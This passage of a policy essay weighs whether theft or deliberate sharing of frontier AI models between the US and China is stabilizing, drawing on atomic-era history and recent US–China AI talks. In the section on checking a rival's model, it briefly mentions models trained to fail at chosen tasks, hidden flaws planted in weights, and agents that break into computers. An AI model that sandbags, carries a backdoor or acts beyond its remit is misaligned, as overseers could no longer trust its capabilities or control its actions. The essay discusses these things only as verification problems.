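Some people did urge an attack. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper the Pentagon released, names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who saw a logic in fighting the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted. In December 1947, a board evaluating the American atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended redefining aggression so that the United States could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Truman should consider this and marked the passage for him. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson, commander of the Air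 War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force's chief of staff removed him.

Historians disagree about how widespread such views were. Gentile quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that only "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans took preventive war seriously. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of the Cold War, admitted that his research had changed his mind and concluded that the impulse was much stronger than many scholars realised. Two of the three reviewers of Trachtenberg's book in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) thought he pressed this point too far. One of them, Richard Betts, also thought he gave too little weight to the difference between preventive and pre-emptive war. The same criticism applies to some of Gentile's examples. The Bikini board, for instance, wanted to prevent a surprise attack,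 which could mean striking only when one seemed imminent.

Moral and political objections mattered as well. Americans liked to think that their country did not strike first, and Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don’t ‘prevent’ anything by war except peace." After the Soviet test he ordered a review of American strategy, which led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, completed in April 1950. *NSC 68* listed war as one of four possible courses, alongside existing policy, isolation and a rapid military build-up. It rejected preventive war, arguing that many Americans would find a deliberate attack repugnant, and that it would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop it from dominating most of Eurasia. But it called for the United States to be ready to strike pre-emptively if a Soviet attack was about to happen.

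This history counts against the most alarming version of the destabilizing case. American leaders expected to lose their monopoly, and some of their advisers urged them to act first, but they did not attack. It is uncertain how far this restraint would carry over to AI. If AI could disable a rival's forces, a state with a monopoly on it would be more tempted to use it than the United States was to use its few dozen bombs in the 1940s. On the other hand, China could retaliate with several hundred nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had none at the time.

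### What the monopoly was worth in negotiations

The American atomic monopoly did not make Stalin more willing to compromise. According to Holloway, American officials hoped it would, but the Soviets took a tough line at a meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945. Stalin thought that giving way would invite more pressure. Some people who want America to win the AI race have a similar hope today, and think that a clear lead would bring China to the negotiating table.

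Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about war but less willing to compromise. The monopoly gave Americans enough confidence to commit to defending Western Europe in 1949, but it did not produce a settlement. A much larger advantage, of the kind Aschenbrenner imagines, might have achieved more, but the United States never had one in the 1940s.

### The hydrogen bomb

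The Soviet test led most directly to the American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion. Los Alamos had studied the idea since the war without finding a workable design. In late 1949 the scientists who advised the government on atomic energy opposed developing it, partly because they thought the weapon would be genocidal. A committee of the secretaries of state and defence and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission recommended finding out whether the bomb was feasible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered its development.

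Soviet physicists had recommended work on a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing about it until he heard of Truman's announcement. He then immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. In the covering letter, Beria wrote that the bomb would be difficult and expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed one because its enemy would have one.

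This is the best evidence in the atomic case that theft is destabilizing. After losing its monopoly, the American government overrode its scientific advisers and decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, and that decision accelerated the Soviet programme. Truman might eventually have approved the bomb even if the monopoly had lasted, and the Soviets might have built one anyway, but the Soviet atomic test made it much harder for either government to wait.

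The discovery of the spying was less important. British police arrested Fuchs on 2 February, two days after Truman's announcement, so the decision was mainly a response to what the Soviet Union could now do rather than to the spying. If this holds for AI, a leader will react strongly to a rival that catches up, with or without theft. Better security would then help prevent such a reaction only to the extent that it kept the rival behind.

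Fuchs had also told the Soviets about American work on the hydrogen bomb, but this helped them less. In 1948 they set up two teams and gave the stolen information to only one. Andrei Sakharov was on the other team, and the Soviet Union tested his own design first, in August 1953. Fuchs had described an approach that the Americans had not managed to make work. A country that steals research ideas may also copy the leading country's mistakes, which is less of a problem when it steals a finished model.

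### Rearmament and the Korean War

Truman's order of 31 January also began the review that led to NSC 68, a National Security Council paper. His directive, quoted in the paper, asked officials to reconsider American aims in light of the Soviet atomic bomb and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze, who led the drafting, thought war considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn. His team expected the Soviet Union to be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack by 1954 or 1955, and called for a rapid build-up of all American forces.

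The proposal looked unrealistic until North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. The war persuaded the government to fund it, and American defence spending tripled by 1953. Officials had drawn up the plan in response to the Soviet bomb, but the communist victory in China in 1949 had also alarmed Washington. The end of the monopoly therefore accounts for only part of the build-up, and espionage for even less.

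The link would be stronger if the bomb had also made Stalin bold enough to approve the invasion, but it probably did not. On 24 September 1949, nearly four weeks after the Soviet test and one day after Truman announced it, the Soviet leadership told the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung not to attack. Stalin did not tell Kim that he was willing to help until 30 January 1950, five months after the test. He explained the change by saying that the Chinese communists could now give more attention to Korea. Holloway thinks that the communist victory in China mattered more to Stalin than the bomb. The Soviet Union had made only enough plutonium for three bombs by the end of 1949, so Stalin could hardly have thought that the nuclear balance had changed much.

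The Soviet bomb played a clearer part in China's decision to enter the war later that year. Chinese leaders who favoured entry argued that their alliance with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would deter the United States from using atomic weapons against them. This is some evidence that catching up can be destabilizing by making a country's allies bolder, although China had other strong reasons to fight once American troops approached its border.

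The United States kept its lead in numbers of weapons. In 1950 it had 369 and the Soviet Union had a handful. By 1962 it had more than 27,000 and the Soviet Union had about 3,300. Knowing how to build the bomb did not enable the Soviet Union to produce as many as the United States, just as copying a model would not give China as many chips to run it on. The United States responded to the Soviet bomb by building far more weapons, whereas the stabilizing case assumes that a leader will see little point in racing if its rival copies what it builds.

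### How long mutual deterrence took

People who think theft is stabilizing can point out that the end of the American monopoly eventually led to mutual deterrence, and that the superpowers never fought each other in a major war. Sakharov later defended his work on these grounds. According to Holloway, he believed the world was safer with more than one nuclear power.

But mutual deterrence took about 15 years to form. In the 1950s each side had a strong incentive to strike first if it thought the other was about to attack. The United States might have destroyed much of the Soviet nuclear force on the ground, and the Soviet Union could have lost most of that force by waiting. Crisis stability was therefore poor while the Soviet Union had enough weapons to be frightening but too few that would survive an attack. Holloway dates the ability of each side to inflict massive destruction on the other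 to the mid-1960s. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) likewise dates the American strategy of "assured destruction" from 1964. By then the two countries had been through crises over Berlin and Cuba.

Fear of nuclear war restrained both governments before their forces were secure. By the mid-1950s, American, Soviet and British leaders all thought such a war would be a catastrophe, and each knew that the others thought so. Neither superpower expected to escape retaliation if it struck first, and neither could rely on accurate warning of an attack. The Soviet Union did not need as many weapons as the United States to deter it, because even a much smaller arsenal could do unbearable damage. The atomic case therefore supports the view that expected theft is stabilizing only if a stolen model could also threaten such damage, which is doubtful if the leader can defend against that model.

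It also took hydrogen-bomb tests to convince these leaders. Eisenhower was shaken by a report on the first large American test, in 1952, and Churchill wrote to him in 1954 that four or five such bombs could kill several million people in London. The same month, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation. Two governments with copies of the same AI model would have to reach a similar understanding in much less than 15 years, without having seen anything like those tests.

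## Tolerated theft and deliberate sharing compared

Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave secrets to the Soviet Union partly because he feared an American monopoly on the atomic bomb. If a rough balance in AI between the United States and China would be safer than a clear American lead, the United States could allow one to develop through tolerated leakage, which means that it chooses not to stop China from obtaining American models but doesn't openly grant access. Or it could share something deliberately, from methods of testing models to complete weights.

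### Six differences

A leader that tolerates theft can't choose who steals its models. Suppose its security is weak enough to give China an 80% chance of stealing a model in a given year, and each of five weaker governments or criminal groups a 10% chance. If their attempts are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five steals the model. A leader that deliberately shares a model with one government at least knows who received the first copy.

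A thief also gets only the files, while a partner could get test results, monitoring tools and advice from the people who trained the model. But deliberate sharing can also mean just letting a rival use a model that stays on the leader's own computers, which is very different from handing over the weights.

| | Tolerated leakage | Access to a model the leader runs | Weights handed over by agreement |
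|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the model? | Anyone able to steal it | Nobody, but a chosen government can use it | A chosen government, and anyone who steals its copy |
| Do safeguards and safety knowledge go with it? | Only what training has built into the weights | The leader's safeguards stay in place | They can, but the recipient may remove the safeguards |
| Does each side know what the other has? | The thief learns something, the leader often nothing | The recipient can test this model, but there may be a better one | Both know about this model, but there may be a better one |
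| Can the leader withdraw it? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the arrangement bind the leader? | No | Only as far as the agreement does | It cannot take this copy back, but it can withhold the next |
| Would domestic politics bear it? | Perhaps, while nobody admits to it | Perhaps, for limited testing | Very unlikely at present |

Access that the leader can withdraw is safer for the leader but reassures its rival less, because the rival might lose the model just when a crisis begins. Handing over the weights avoids that problem, but the leader can never reverse the decision.

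### Openness about the bomb

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the earliest well-known case for sharing. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project before the bomb was ready, without giving technical details. He thought an early approach might lead to international control, and that silence would cause suspicion and an arms race. In September, Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea and agreed to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

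Stalin already knew about the Manhattan Project from his spies, so Bohr's proposal to inform him would have given him little new information. Its value would have come from the Americans choosing to tell him. Instead, his spies' reports showed him that his allies were hiding the project from him, which is very unlikely to have made him trust them more.

In a September 1945 memorandum, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, proposed that the United States approach the Soviet Union directly and offer to stop work on atomic bombs if the British and Soviets did the same. He expected the Soviets to have the bomb in four to 20 years, and thought the exact date mattered less than their relations with the United States by then. He reasoned that a secret that won't last is worth trading early. The same reasoning applies to a government that expects its AI models to be stolen, since an offer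 to share them is worth less once the rival has a copy.

Truman's cabinet was divided, and in October he said publicly that the United States would not share its knowledge of how to make the bomb. Officials then looked for a plan that depended less on trust. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have a warning and plants of their own.

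Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators that no great power could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and the talks failed. Stalin probably wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered, so a better plan would probably have failed too.

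American politics was moving away from sharing in any case. News of the Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was debating a law on atomic energy. The law it passed that summer ended atomic sharing even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Theft can thus make deliberate sharing harder once it becomes public, which counts against the view that leakage is a first step towards cooperation.

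### Locks and shields

Later American governments had more success sharing ways to make weapons safer. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. American officials described the idea publicly in 1962, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, though it's unclear how much the American disclosure contributed.

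Such help has limits even when both countries would benefit. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but had not given it these locks. Some officials feared that the locks would reveal too much about American weapons, and the same worry had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing them with China. Pakistan feared that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons. A government offered an AI model by its rival would similarly fear flaws hidden in the weights, although a thief has to worry about planted flaws too.

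Reagan made a far bigger offer when he said he would share a planned defence against nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union, so that neither country need fear the other's advantage. At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev told him that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not share even milking machines. The summit ended without an agreement, mainly because Reagan refused to limit research on the defence to the laboratory.

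Gorbachev's objection applies to AI. The United States restricts the chips that China can buy and rent, so China has little reason to believe an American promise to share the models those chips produce. The promise would be easier to believe if smaller acts of sharing had come first.

### How help can provide information

William Spaniel's *Scientific Intelligence, Nuclear Assistance, and Bargaining* (2022) offers a reason why a state might assist a rival's nuclear research even though this makes a bomb easier to build. The state can offer concessions to persuade its rival not to build a bomb, but it may not know how much to offer because it doesn't know how easily the rival could build one. Assistance can reduce that uncertainty, and the state may benefit more from this than it is harmed by making the bomb easier to build.

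Suppose, for illustration, that a bomb would bring the rival concessions worth 10 and would cost either 2 or 8 to build, with equal probability. The rival would then gain 8 or 2 by building, so it will give up the bomb for any offer at least that large. The other state loses the amount it offers if the rival accepts, and 12 if the rival builds.

If the state doesn't know which kind of rival it faces, it can always prevent the bomb by offering 8. But offering 2 brings an average loss of only 7, so the state takes the risk, and half the time the rival builds. If the state's scientists help the rival with civilian research, the rival's building costs fall by 1, but the scientists learn which kind of rival it is. The state can then offer 9 or 3 as needed.

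| What happens | Loss if the rival could build cheaply | Loss if building would be costly | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 12, because the rival builds | 2 | 7 |
| Open help, which reveals the rival's ability | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| The same help through theft, which reveals nothing | 12, because the rival builds | 3 | 7.5 |

Open help is worthwhile in this example because it prevents the bomb every time. Theft strengthens the rival just as much, but the other state learns nothing from it, so theft is worse than no help at all. This counts against tolerated leakage, because a leader that tolerates a theft learns nothing about the rival's engineers. If its own engineers worked beside them, it could learn how well they use a model.

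The calculation is a weaker argument for sharing model weights. If help lowered the rival's costs by 2 instead of 1, the average loss would return to 7 and the advantage would disappear. Finished weights can strengthen a rival much more than a civilian research programme would, so the information would have to be that much more valuable.

### Checking a rival's model

Habryka hopes that theft would let rivals check on each other, but permitted access might serve the same purpose. The leader could let its rival's experts question a model running on the leader's own computers. However, the leader might give them an older model, deliberately weaken the right one, or keep a better one elsewhere.

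Technical methods could solve some of this. The leader could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and use special hardware to show that the model's answers came from that file. Deliberate weakening is harder to rule out because a model can be trained to fail at particular tasks. Inspectors could retrain a copy on the leader's premises to see whether any hidden abilities returned.

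Nobody can prove that the leader has no better model than the one it shared or the one a thief stole. Counting chips could help by showing whether the leader has enough unexplained computing power to train another frontier model, though a better training method would need fewer chips. Habryka accepted that access would provide much of the benefit he wanted if someone could solve these problems.

Access also carries a risk of distillation, but a strict limit on the number of questions would make it much harder while still allowing inspection. The Chinese distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported involved millions of exchanges, while inspectors could learn a good deal from a few thousand well-chosen questions.

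### Building it together

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, propose a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two governments would share control and tax revenue equally. Both countries would get the most powerful AI at the same time, so neither would have to fear the other suddenly gaining an advantage.

They compare the AI race to a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner half a mile from the finish might reasonably run against an opponent with ten miles to go, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. They conclude that Chinese progress gives the United States more reason to cooperate.

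The reasoning depends on how bad losing is compared with how good winning is. Suppose each state values dominating its rival at 1, a truce at 0 and being dominated at −3. If a state's chance of winning is *p*, racing is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*), so it prefers a truce unless *p* is above 75%. A leader with a 90% chance would race. If expected theft cut its chance to 60%, both states would prefer the truce. Expected theft could therefore help keep the peace by making the leader willing to share, even if leakage is a poor way to share.

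But a state that prefers a truce may still break it. The racing models discussed earlier suggest that cheating is most tempting when rivals are nearly level, because a small effort can decide the outcome. Goldstein and Salib answer that in a race where each step ahead is worth more than the last, the first steps away from a tie are worth little. In their illustration, an AI that is 5% better brings a 5% advantage, while one that is 10% better brings a 20% advantage. This is reassuring only if each state expects to notice and match the other's first step, since a state that could secretly build an AI 10% better would gain the full 20% advantage.

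They recognise that each country would suspect the other of racing in secret, so they want enough transparency to show that the joint laboratory has the best model in the world. Weaker models would matter less, so inspectors could ignore most of the industry. They cite New START, a treaty under which the United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons and inspected each other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, so such an arrangement can fail just when tension is high. The two governments would also have to stop their own companies from overtaking the joint laboratory, a much greater intervention than either has yet attempted.

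Sharing safety research would require less, because the United States could teach Chinese developers to control their models without handing over any weights. It would benefit from doing so if an accident with Chinese AI could harm Americans. However, a small improvement in safety could persuade a developer to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, as Stafford and colleagues found in their model. Some safety methods also make models more useful, so the two countries would have to choose carefully what to share.

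Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more doubtful about formal limits on AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need visible facilities with few other uses, but civilian and military AI are often the same system and are used throughout a modern economy. Inspectors could verify a limit only by searching so widely that they would uncover military and commercial secrets.

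Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that the leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable. Members would agree on distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Companies would join because members could charge governments more and outsiders could lose access to valuable markets. The cartel would share standards rather than models. Leaked weights would undermine the cartel, because a thief could run them on ordinary hardware and ignore its rules.

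### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The real negotiations are much more modest. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' published texts, in which the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

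It is unclear whether the channel covers theft. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an incident, and gave a stolen model as his first example. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had other cases in mind, such as an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers or accidentally shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, pointed out that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to tell each other.

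On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be a small form of shared safety research. He did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides might next discuss how to classify AI risks, what they must report and how quickly. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next session.

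Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen before then. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits. The Czech report also noted that Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons in human hands.

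By late November, the dialogue had produced a promise to set up a channel, a plan to compare testing methods and a spoken understanding about military AI. None of this gives either country access to the other's models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most cooperation the relationship could sustain.

### Whether sharing arms an adversary

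The obvious objection to sharing is that China could use an American model against the United States by searching for flaws in American networks, designing weapons or speeding up Chinese AI research. The United States could not recover the weights under any agreement. If China made more military use of equally good AI than the United States did, as Amodei feared, sharing would produce Chinese superiority instead of balance.

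Sharing the models would help China more than theft would, so the reply that China will steal them anyway is only partly true. On the earlier estimate, regular theft would still leave China about five months behind on average, while immediate sharing would leave it level. Sharing would also remove China's risk of failing to steal a model at all.

A better reply is that the leader can share things that protect both countries more than they strengthen the rival. Warnings about a runaway AI agent, methods for testing models and ways to guard weights from terrorists fit this description fairly well. Better security would also make Chinese models harder for Americans to steal, but a government that wants balance should accept that. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller counts technology-sharing among the rewards that could make a rival prefer peace to attacking an AI project. Anything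 the leader shares for that purpose has to be valuable enough that losing it would hurt the rival.

The leader could also share in stages and stop if the rival cheated, as the American plans of 1946 intended. The failure of those plans shows how hard it is to agree on the order of the steps, but small exchanges don't require either side to give up its main weapon first. The objection therefore applies strongly to handing over frontier weights now, but much less to sharing safety methods or allowing supervised tests.

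American politicians seem to make about the same distinction. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share America's lead, according to VOA. On 20 November he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, and that "Whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A president who describes the race that way could defend an incident channel to voters, but not giving away model weights.

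### Whether leakage could be a policy

An American president could hardly announce that China was free to steal American models. The announcement would encourage other thieves, and Congress would demand to know why prosecutors still charged people like Linwei Ding. The companies own the models and have reasons to protect them, so to keep theft possible the government would have to forbid or discourage better security. Openly sharing models with China would be less embarrassing, because the president could ask for something in return.

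A secret policy of tolerating theft would avoid the scandal while it stayed secret, but would do little to reassure China. Chinese leaders already expect some thefts to succeed, and a policy they did not know about could not change that expectation. They could not tell deliberate tolerance from incompetence, and would have no promise to rely on if American security improved. If someone later exposed the policy, the next government would probably tighten security abruptly, which could leave China with one powerful stolen model and little hope of another.

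Weak security has one advantage over a promise to share model weights. Strong security takes years to build, so if the United States hasn't started, it can't quickly stop the theft. China could rely on that delay more safely than on an American president's word. But the United States could begin the work quietly, and China might learn of it only when its thefts started to fail.

Governments can still choose how much to spend on security, and Hendrycks has openly argued that preventing theft by superpowers should be a lower priority than preventing theft by terrorists. A government could adopt these priorities without embarrassment. It would be accepting leakage so that it could do other things first, and it could change its mind later.
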